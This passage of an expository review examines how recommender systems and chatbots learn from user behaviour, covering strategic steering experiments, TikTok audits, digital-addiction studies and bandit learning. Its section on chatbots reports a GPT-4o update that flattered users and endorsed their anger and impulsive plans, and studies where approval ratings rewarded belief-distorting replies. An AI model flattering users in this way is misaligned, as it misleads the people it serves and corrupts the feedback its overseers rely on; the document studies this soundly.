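Haghtalab and colleagues show that the loss is often much smaller. When the buyer's value is fixed, for instance, the seller can try one informative price, then charge a price it already knows to be safe while it waits. If the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ plus the buyer's effective horizon, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds and a horizon of 10, that is about 110, compared with 100 without the horizon term, ignoring constants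 and logarithmic factors. In other settings, such as classifying people who adjust their data to get a better result, patience still multiplies the regret.

This method also requires the seller to know how patient the buyer is. A seller that doesn't know can instead run several versions of the algorithm, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and combine what they learn. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this works for fixed-value pricing and for a family of security games, in which a defender learns where an attacker will strike, though the guarantee is weaker.

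These losses fall on the learner, and users can lose more. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, the buyer no longer has anything worthwhile to gain by refusing a price of 0.50. She buys, and the seller learns her value and again takes almost all the surplus. The worker in the music example, whose critical horizon was 5 items, would have to skip the singer 50 times before the service responded. Since she loses 0.8 with each skip, she would listen instead, and the service would have sincere data showing that she plays the singer every time. On the film service, where both sides wanted the same thing, a delay would stop the horror fan from hiding her comedies but leave her with the feed that is only 60 per cent to her taste.

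## Whether people anticipate the learning and whether acting on it works

The optimistic argument assumes that users ignore what the learner will infer, while Shirali's model assumes that they understand the learner well enough to steer it. Researchers have used a lab experiment and several surveys to study which kind of user is more common. To study whether steering a real feed works, they have mainly used automated accounts on TikTok.

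### An experiment with a music player

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* used a custom-built music player, because a platform's records don't show why someone pressed "like". With their own player, the researchers could change what people believed about the algorithm without changing the songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. About 70 per cent used music recommendation services at least a few times a week.

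Each participant used the player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The songs came at random from a collection of 196, whatever the participant did. At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, based on their behaviour. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like, so only the first half had anything to gain by steering their recommendations.

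Before the second session, the researchers also split participants into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the third no information about it. These are the average effects on behaviour in the second session.

| Behaviour | Told that likes count, compared with no information | Told that listening time counts, compared with no information | Expecting personal recommendations, compared with not |
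|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | no clear change | no clear change | +3.0 |
| Pauses, restarts and jumps within a song | no clear change | no clear change | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song | no clear change | no clear change | about 18% shorter |

People who thought the algorithm used their likes and dislikes gave an average of 11.7 of them, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it used their listening time. The listening-time group also gave fewer than people who received no information, although nobody had mentioned likes to them. They had probably arrived believing that likes matter, and the message about listening time weakened that belief. The researchers also expected this group to exaggerate by staying longer with songs they wanted more of and leaving others sooner. Their listening times were more uneven, but the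 difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Participants may have just done what they thought the researchers wanted. This could plausibly explain why people pressed "like" more often when told that likes count. It is a less plausible explanation for why the promise of recommendations made people pause, restart and jump around more, because that promise mentioned no particular button.

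One result fits the steering explanation badly, though. If people adapt to an algorithm for their own benefit, information about it should affect those who expect recommendations from it more than those who don't. The researchers found no clear sign of this on any measure. People with nothing to gain responded to the information about as strongly as everyone else, perhaps out of habits formed on Spotify or to help the study. The response to the promise of recommendations is therefore better evidence that people look ahead.

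The averages also don't show that participants misrepresented their tastes. A sincere person who wants good recommendations might well rate more songs and skip faster. But the group that expected recommendations spent less time on each song, even though both groups' songs came from the same random pool. A service that measured enjoyment by listening time would wrongly record this group as liking the music less. At least one participant did give a false signal. They loved Blink-182 and wanted more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a song by the band that they hated.

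The promise of recommendations had a larger effect on people who used music services more than once a week. They gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 among less frequent users, which makes sense if people steer more when they have more to gain. Younger and older participants differed mainly in how they steered, although the researchers had expected younger people to steer more. Participants under 35 made 5.6 extra fast skips, compared with 1.3 among older participants, who seemed to rely more on the other controls.

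The experiment can't show how many people steer in ordinary use, because a large change in a few people and a small change in everyone can produce the same average. Participants also had information that users of real services mostly have to guess. The experiment doesn't test whether steering works either, because the songs were random and nothing a participant did could improve the next one.

### What people say they do

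After the experiment, the researchers asked participants, "Do you ever try to 'talk' to your algorithm or 'hide' things from it?" ChatGPT classified 47 per cent of the answers as definite steering on real platforms, 28 per cent as no steering and 25 per cent as unclear. These figures are rough, partly because the question included examples of steering and came right after an experiment about it. The classification also varied. The researchers ran it in ten separate sessions and report a standard deviation of 19 percentage points around the 47 per cent.

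The participants' descriptions are more informative. Some kept several YouTube accounts so that opening a friend's link wouldn't affect their main one. Others used private browsing, or left a playlist running for a day or two to get more of a genre. One person clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they enjoyed, to stop YouTube from pigeonholing them.

Haupt and colleagues took more care not to lead respondents when they surveyed 100 American TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023. Most were between 30 and 59, older than TikTok's typical audience. About 60 per cent said they did something to influence their feed. The most common methods were watching more of what they wanted to see (21 per cent) and using explicit signals such as likes and follows (17 per cent). Users who were responding sincerely to what they saw could also do either of these things.

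Haupt and colleagues also asked a question that comes closer to measuring how many people hide their tastes: whether they would behave differently if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record what they watched. Fifty-nine said no, including 14 who didn't want to lose personalisation. Nine said they would watch things they currently avoid to keep similar content out of their feed, and another nine said they would explore more. Ten more would watch content they found embarrassing or risky, but that has more to do with privacy than with steering the feed. So about 18 in 100 reported holding back for the sake of their feed, far fewer than the 60 who said they tried to influence it. Some people may hold back without noticing, but on this evidence only a minority deliberately hide their tastes, as in the film example.

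### Steering other people's feeds

Users also try to influence what strangers see. In a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 of 100 participants recruited through Prolific said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided interacting with it, to affect other people's feeds. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to engage more with books by marginalised authors, whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

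This can work because many recommenders use *collaborative filtering*, which predicts one person's tastes from the behaviour of others with similar records. In the paper's model, the learner can't try every item on every user. It keeps only the strongest patterns in people's ratings, which include all forms of engagement.

Suppose 400 readers rate a bestseller 1 and a niche book 0, while 16 others do the reverse. In this example, the strength of each pattern, or its *singular value*, is the rating times the square root of the number of people who share it, which is 20 for the bestseller and 4 for the niche book. If the learner discards every pattern with a strength of 5 or less, it learns nothing about the 16 readers and recommends the bestseller to them too.

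Now suppose 100 of the bestseller's readers protest by rating the niche book 0.5, although it doesn't interest them. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 5.8, so the learner keeps it and recommends the niche book to the 16 people who want it. The learner still recommends the bestseller to the protesters, because they rate it higher. With only 30 protesters, the strength would be 4.8 and the protest would fail. If the protesters rated the niche book above 1, the learner would start recommending it to them too.

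A platform whose payoff is total engagement gains from this protest. The sum of the ratings in the example rises from 416 to 466, and the entire increase comes from people who think they are resisting the algorithm. A platform that cares only about accurate recommendations also gains, because 16 more people get the book they want.

The first of these gains follows almost directly from how the model defines engagement, because the protest consists of extra engagement, which the model adds to the total. If protesters had a fixed amount of time and spent less of it on other books, the platform might gain nothing. The model also leaves out the protesters' effort, since it measures welfare only by what the platform recommends. A boycott, in which people withhold engagement, would lower the platform's payoff by the same measure of engagement.

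The researchers also simulated a protest with data from Goodreads, a site where readers log their books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on altered records in which 80 per cent of mainstream readers had added a niche book and other titles by niche authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. A real campaign would probably recruit a much smaller share of mainstream readers.

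### Testing TikTok's "not interested" button

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* used automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app. Each account first watched 25 videos on one topic from the search results. It then went through 200 videos in its main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers copied each account's viewing history to new accounts to compare accounts that had the same history but later behaved differently.

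In an initial test, accounts with a history of watching cooking videos each went through another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 per cent for those that skipped it, and 4.75 per cent for those that marked it "not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in a feed with no personalisation. At that rate, a user who wanted no cooking videos would still see about one in every 21 videos shown.

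The accounts that used the button watched each cooking video before marking it. In Shirali's model, a signal like this works only if the user also refuses the tempting content often enough, but TikTok changed the feed even though these accounts didn't refuse it. This suggests that TikTok responds to the button itself and doesn't only predict viewing time from past viewing.

The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each of three topics. After 200 videos of skipping or using the button, some accounts went back to watching the topic while others kept rejecting it. They counted a relapse when the returning account saw significantly more of the topic than the one that kept rejecting it.

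| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed after showing interest | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share of feed with no interest shown | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which the button worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Relapses after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Relapses after using the button | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Overall, accounts relapsed in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. The learner gets the same signal from a user who has changed her mind about cooking as from one who is trying to stop gambling and gives in one evening. A relapse serves the first user well, but for the second it means that one evening can undo many refusals.

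These results show that people can get rid of a topic, but not that they can get a feed they like. The accounts had no other interests, so those that succeeded ended up with roughly a new user's feed. Real users might replace the topic with something better, but they are less persistent than a program that rejects every relevant video. They may not find the button, since TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press. The researchers say that a statistically significant drop in unwanted videos can still disappoint users, which may explain why some people report that the button doesn't work. TikTok also lets people refresh their feed or filter out keywords, but the experiment didn't test these options.

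Audits like this one can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found significant changes. Data obtained from TikTok under European privacy law also suggested that the recommender may ignore explicit actions in some audit scenarios. If so, an audit could underestimate the effect of the same action when a real person takes it.

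### Foresight based on a rough theory

Most people in these surveys understand that the algorithm learns from them, and roughly half say they act on this. Few describe the careful planning that the models assume, so these users are best described as partly anticipating the learning. However, the respondents do online tasks for pay and may think about algorithms more than most people do. The studies also cover only music, video, books and social media, and none tests whether people rate a chatbot's answers with its later behaviour in mind.

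Users' theories of the algorithm are often guesses. Haupt and colleagues asked people what they would watch to get more sport in their feed, and most chose videos on beard-cutting and weight loss. Across several such questions, more than half explained their choices by what men and women typically watch. This guess may be reasonable, because collaborative filtering would link beards to sport if the same people watched both. Other respondents had weaker theories. One talked about topics near the phone to bring them into the feed, and another clicked on a video, left, clicked again and then searched for the topic, without knowing whether any of this helped.

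Even researchers disagree about which signals matter most on TikTok. An earlier audit cited in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* found that follows and viewing time had the most influence. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real users' data that found likes and follows had the most, and that classed only 30 to 50 per cent of the videos as personalised. If viewing time matters a lot, a user who withholds her like but watches to the end may be shown more of what she meant to avoid.

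Users' mistaken theories about the algorithm weaken the case that they can steer it more than the case that anticipation distorts the data. To steer it successfully, a user has to be roughly right about how it responds. The distortion that Cen and colleagues describe requires only that her behaviour depend on her beliefs about the algorithm, right or wrong. In the music experiment, a sentence about likes changed people's behaviour, although the music player chose songs at random.

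People who know how the algorithm works don't always act on that knowledge. One TikTok user told Haupt and colleagues that a certain kind of video kept appearing because they nearly always got "sucked into" watching it. The user had seen most of the videos before and mainly wanted background noise, but kept watching despite knowing that the algorithm would take this as a sign that they liked the videos.

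## Whether engagement matches what people want on reflection

That TikTok user repeatedly watched videos they had mostly seen before, which gave the algorithm evidence of a taste they didn't have. Researchers have tried to measure how common this is by asking people which items they want to see, comparing how long people use an app with how long they would choose in advance to use it, and checking whether people feel better when they use it less. These measures can give different results. A woman may want to see every post in her feed and still wish she spent less time reading it, and cutting that time may not improve her mood much.

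### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 American users with those in a chronological feed. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes.

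A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed, and the researchers added the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary).

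| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The overall result slightly favours the algorithm. Participants could answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and on a three-point scale a standard deviation can't be more than one step. The gain of 0.06 standard deviations is therefore equivalent to at most six tweets in a hundred moving up a step, and the loss on political tweets to at most 18 in a hundred moving down one. The ranked feed made readers angrier, but it also made them a little happier, by 0.12 standard deviations.

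Twitter's experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. But judged by what people say they want, that feed is barely better than an unranked one, and its political tweets are worse than the unranked feed's. So the optimistic argument's condition that engagement tracks what people want on reflection held weakly for the feed as a whole and failed for politics.

The audit covers two weeks in February 2023, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Stated preferences can also mislead. Someone who wishes she didn't want angry political tweets might tell a researcher that she doesn't want them.

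### Time people would rather not have spent

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured unwanted use directly. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed a program that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants could use the program to set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set ones that constrained their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, which a person whose choices always matched her plans would have no reason to do.

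The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests using these apps is partly a habit.

Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately but, like the TikTok user, hardly acted on it. They knew about the payments three weeks in advance, so they could have earned more by starting to weaken the habit early. Their response was only 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully account for their habits.

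From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that participants would use the six apps 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes a day less, if they had no self-control problems. The estimate is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits saved because, in their model, overuse on one day strengthens the habit on the next. It also depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to price. The surveys guided participants through setting limits, and the researchers think simply offering the tool would have had less effect.

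Participants vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. When the researchers asked about phone use in general, about 42 per cent wanted no change and about 40 per cent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

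These figures show that total time overstates how much people want to use the apps. They don't show that the algorithms rank items wrongly, because the ranking would stay the same if people spent too long on every item equally. The experiment recorded time per app, not per item, so we can't tell from it whether the excess was concentrated on particular kinds of content. The recorded time would also include habitual checking of messages from friends, which has little to do with ranking.

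### Smaller effects on well-being

Even if a third of social media use is unwanted, cutting it has had only small measured effects on well-being. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the group that received payments improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of well-being, and the group with time limits improved by a statistically insignificant 0.04. The gains came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither group showed a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

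Studies in which people gave up a platform found effects of similar size. Four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations in one experiment, and five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved it by about 0.05 in another. Allcott and colleagues point out that 0.09 is roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy, so it isn't trivial for a free intervention.

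The small effects are easier to understand if most unwanted minutes are nearly worthless rather than harmful. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, which is less than 30 cents per excess hour at 48 excess minutes a day. The total for all American users is about $20 billion a year. Estimates of what consumers gain from individual platforms run from $50 billion to over $300 billion, so people can use a service too much and still be much better off with it.

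But such estimates hold everyone else's use fixed. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Bursztyn and others in which a platform had positive value for its users, but negative total value once the costs to non-users were included. Some people stay on a platform because their friends are there, although they would prefer that nobody used it. Their engagement is deliberate, so more self-control would not bring it into line with what they want.

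### A chatbot trained on approval

A chatbot company can record whether users approve of an answer, which looks more like a considered judgement than viewing time does. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, after the update caused the model to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more flattering. After initial training, the company had the model write answers, scored them using several signals, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

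Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery specifically, and it chose to trust the users over the testers. It completed the launch on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

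Kleinberg and colleagues' well-meaning platform makes the same mistake. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is an early assessment by the company itself, and it says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It gives no figures that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI reversed the launch partly because of user feedback, so feedback also helped expose the problem.

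### Whether people prefer flattery

Users' approval is a misleading signal for training a chatbot only if they approve of replies that serve them worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives. Half used a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and half used one that was less likely to take their side.

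After eight exchanges, the participants with the flattering chatbot felt about 25 per cent more strongly that they were in the right, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the flattering replies 9 per cent higher in quality.

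Whether the flattering chatbot served these participants worse is partly a matter of judgement. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, so there was some reason to think they should apologise. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured intentions straight after one conversation, not what people later did or whether they were glad of the advice.

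In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached more favourable conclusions. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more flattering.

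The ordinary chatbot was already flattering, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from that leaning, reducing the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the useful information in its replies outweighed the flattery. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

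The more flattering version weakened this benefit, though it didn't make choices more extreme than having no chatbot. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, and weaker evidence suggested they were less willing to use it again.

The two sets of results would be compatible if people like roughly the amount of flattery they already get from chatbots. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a chatbot about as flattering as commercial systems to a less flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred an ordinary chatbot, also about as flattering as the average commercial system, to a more flattering one. If people do like the current level, training on approval would keep chatbots near it rather than make them ever more flattering, although the GPT-4o update suggests that they can overshoot.

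What people want from a conversation probably matters too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which one they most wanted to keep talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with a third in an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An algorithm that learned only from their choices could not distinguish a wish for company from a wish for good advice.

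### What thumbs and comparisons contain

In these experiments, researchers varied the flattery on purpose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) instead examined three datasets in which people compared answers, of the kind developers can use to train chatbots. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Training a chatbot on such data would put some pressure on it to agree with users, but much of that pressure would apply when the users were right.

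Ratings from ordinary use are more worrying. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave a thumbs-up more often than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The pattern changed in conversations where such a distortion had actually taken place. Approval was then well below average for distorted value judgements and actions, but above average for distorted beliefs about reality. A likely explanation is that people who act on bad advice often see the result, while people who have come to believe something false still think the chatbot is right. If so, low approval would reveal only the harms that users notice.

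### Heavy use and companionship

We can learn little from a single conversation about how talking to a chatbot every evening affects someone. The 2026 study in which most people chose the flattering chatbot also found, in other experiments, that such chatbots made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. If that holds more widely, a user could approve of every conversation while the rest of her social life got worse.

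Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that regular users are easier to mislead. The chatbot moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it moved others. But these people used AI tools in general and were making decisions in an experiment. Someone who relies on a chatbot for friendship may respond differently.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) looked at what people write online about flattery from ChatGPT. In about 9.5 per cent of the discussions it covered, users raised serious concerns, such as constant validation making people feel justified in cutting off relationships. Others valued the emotional support during difficult times, or a place to explore ideas without being judged. People who post about a chatbot aren't typical of its users, and their accounts can't establish what the chatbot caused.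 But these accounts suggest that the same warm reply can help one person and harm another, so an average approval rating is a poor guide to either effect.

### Asking people directly

A platform can ask people what they want on reflection. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats the preferences people express through settings and controls as the best evidence, where available. Only a fraction of users use these controls, though, and surveys usually reach few people. The platform can train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, but it then depends on those predictions being accurate.

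Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on survey answers by taking the roughly twenty tweets each participant rated and keeping the ten that the participant most wanted to see. The tweets in this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's ranking, and made readers happier. But nobody used the feed, and the researchers chose its tweets using survey answers that a real platform would have to predict.

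The simulated feed also contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. This may be bad for public debate but still serve the reader. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by deliberate choice, in which case a feed that satisfied their considered wishes would still be politically one-sided.

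### Asking later

When people judge a choice afterwards, they can take its consequences into account. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends outside surveys of how many users regret their time on a platform or feel a loss of control, to check whether the platform serves their long-term preferences. Korganbekova and Zuber recorded similar evidence from behaviour, in the form of furniture returns and repeat purchases, in a real deployment at Wayfair.

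After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but it didn't explain how it would measure this. One difficulty is working out which items were responsible, because a person who regrets an evening of 200 clips gives the algorithm only one piece of information about all of them. A person's later judgement is also a poor measure when the harm includes a change in what they believe, as the ratings of Claude suggest. Users who know that their answers shape the feed may also adjust those answers, just as they adjust their clicks.

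### Watching for return visits

Agarwal and colleagues infer satisfaction from late return visits, without asking users any questions. But they tested this method on synthetic data, which can't show whether real users' impulses fade faster than their satisfaction.

After the payments stopped in the digital addiction experiment, the reduction in use shrank from 19 to 12 minutes a day in three weeks. At that rate, it would halve about every four and a half weeks. Satisfaction faded about as slowly in the earlier illustration of the method, so the method could mistake a real habit for satisfaction. This calculation is rough because it uses only two noisy averages, and some people may have kept their use low because they had found something better to do. But it gives a reason to test the method against what users say before relying on return visits.

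### Running experiments for longer

A company can also run a *holdout experiment*, in which it keeps a random group of users on an old version of its algorithm for months and compares them with everyone else. The Netflix experiment worked this way, but it recorded only engagement. A longer experiment gives a better picture of lasting engagement, but the company can tell whether people are better served only if it measures that too.

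Milli and colleagues cite 2023 research by Guess and others on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram. That research found no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. This result counts in favour of engagement ranking, or at least against the view that the momentary reactions in the Twitter audit add up to lasting hostility.

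But holdout experiments can miss effects that reach both groups. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people write more of them, and some will appear in the feeds of users who don't have the algorithm. The difference between the groups then understates the algorithm's effect.

Companies can also design the learning algorithm to account for longer-term effects. In simulations based on two real datasets, the algorithm in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* clearly outperformed methods that account only for the next interaction, and it often came close to the best possible schedule of breaks. It still optimizes for engagement, so a user who returned every day out of habit would count as a success.

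### Rewarding a recommender for letting go

Livella and colleagues propose a recommender with two opposing parts. The first earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. The second earns a point when she avoids content and loses one when she stays too long.

They tested it on simulated users, running 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user. When the two parts learned separately, compulsive use fell, but many users eventually left. Slowing the first part's learning helped because it gave the second part time to adapt before users settled into long sessions. The best version let each response update both parts. It substantially reduced compulsive use while keeping more users in stable, moderate use, and it still worked with 16 kinds of content instead of 4.

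A platform might accept this version more readily than one that drives its users away. But all the evidence comes from simulation, and the researchers report that addiction persisted under some difficult conditions. The design also assumes that long sessions are bad for people, so its second part would try to cut short even a session the viewer had looked forward to, such as an evening of woodworking lessons.

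## Whether sincere responses are enough

Suppose a user watches what she likes, likes what is good for her, and never thinks about the algorithm. Her responses are as reliable as the optimistic argument requires, but they cover only the items she has tried. The algorithm can still settle on the wrong item, or learn much more about some items than others. The items can also get worse, because the people who make them respond to the algorithm.

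### Better items that nobody tries

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies people who arrive one at a time, see how earlier arrivals fared with each item, and pick whatever looks best. The setting is modelled on online reviews. These people are myopic in that they ignore what their choices could teach later arrivals.

Suppose one podcast satisfies 60 per cent of listeners and a second satisfies 80 per cent, but nobody knows this. Each starts with one review. There is a 12 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.2) that the first podcast's review is good and the second's is bad. The next listener then picks the first podcast. Its average stays above zero because of that one good review, however many later listeners it disappoints. The second podcast's average stays at zero because nobody tries it again.

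In that case, about 200 of every thousand listeners are dissatisfied but needn't have been. The loss grows in proportion to the number of listeners, and more data doesn't help, because it is all about the first podcast. Starting with more reviews makes this outcome rarer but doesn't rule it out.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that such failures occur for a wide range of myopic behaviour. Their results hold whether people judge an uncertain item generously or harshly, as long as their guesses stay within a margin of error around its record. The results also cover greedy algorithms, so a platform that uses one can make the same mistake as the listeners.

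*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) stresses that exploration is still needed even when individuals may explore for themselves. People sometimes try several podcasts for their own benefit, but they then have no reason to consider what later listeners would gain from one more trial.

A platform that wants more exploration can't always choose the item, because users often pick from a list. Agarwal, Niazadeh and Patil (2024) show in *Misalignment, Learning, and Ranking* that it can change the order of the list instead. If people consider only the first few entries, the platform can get them to try a neglected item by moving their favourite further down. When items' average payoffs are stable, the platform's regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of users. The paper was motivated by impulsive choices, such as easy workouts on a fitness app, but the method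 only requires that position affects what people pick.

### Recommendations that people follow blindly

A learner can also stop learning because its users trust it. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) gives the example of a navigation app that has traffic data but lacks local drivers' knowledge of the roads. The app observes only whether the driver took the route it recommended, not how the trip went.

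Suppose a side road usually saves 1 minute compared with the main road, but a navigation app estimates 3 because it doesn't account for an awkward junction. Traffic can make the side road up to 10 minutes faster or slower than usual, with every value equally likely, and only the app has the traffic data. The app recommends the side road unless traffic slows it by more than 3 minutes.

A driver who understands this follows the app every time. When it recommends the side road, traffic is making that road 3.5 minutes faster than usual on average, so she expects to save 4.5 minutes. When it recommends the main road, she expects the side road to take 5.5 minutes longer. She never overrides the app, so it never corrects its mistake. But on one trip in ten, traffic slows the side road by between 1 and 3 minutes, and the app still recommends it, although the main road would be a minute faster on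 average. She loses about 100 minutes over 1,000 trips and 1,000 minutes over 10,000.

In the full model, trips vary more, and occasionally a driver's own knowledge matters enough for her to ignore the app. The app therefore keeps learning, but very slowly. Komiyama and Noda prove that the number of drivers needed for each further improvement rises exponentially as the app's estimates improve, so the total loss still grows roughly in proportion to the number of drivers.

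Their remedy is a third message for when the two routes look about equal. Suppose the app gives this message when traffic slows the side road by 2 to 4 minutes. The driver knows the side road usually saves only 1 minute, so she takes the main road. If it usually saved more than 3, she would have taken the side road. Her choice therefore shows that the app's estimate of the usual saving was too high.

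With this third message, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many drivers use the app, and in one simulation it was 99 per cent lower. No driver has to take a worse route to help later drivers. The result depends on users having information that the recommender lacks. This is more plausible for a driver in her own neighbourhood than for a viewer choosing between two unfamiliar series.

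### When variety among users replaces exploration

Greedy learning doesn't always fail. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a language model that adapts to each user. Users choose between sampled answers, and the learner treats each person's taste as an individual weighting of a shared set of features.

Suppose some users mainly want detail and others mainly want warmth. From their combined choices, the learner can work out how detailed and how warm each answer is. If everyone wanted the two in the same proportions, it could learn only how each answer rates on both features combined.

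Kang proves that a greedy learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit when users' tastes are varied enough to cover every difference between answers that could change which one is best. Otherwise, every learner in a broad class has regret that grows at least logarithmically. Logarithmic growth would still be much milder than the loss in the podcast example, since the average loss per round would go to zero.

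This learner is also less greedy than the podcast listeners. It samples answers at random, favouring those it rates highly, so any answer the original model could give keeps some chance of appearing, whereas the neglected podcast is never tried again. Kang also counts regret as if each user received only the learner's top-rated answer, which leaves out the loss to users when random sampling gives them a worse one. The proof assumes that the best answer always beats the next best by a clear margin.

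### A reminder to go to sleep

A field experiment suggests that the learners on large platforms can also miss things that people would watch. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the app ran a campaign of videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For a random tenth of users, it raised the videos' ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. About 18 per cent of this group received one, compared with 2 per cent of other users.

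In a sample of 200,000 people, the group that got the boost used the app 14.75 per cent more at night during the campaign and 2.18 per cent more overall. Eight weeks later, their night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

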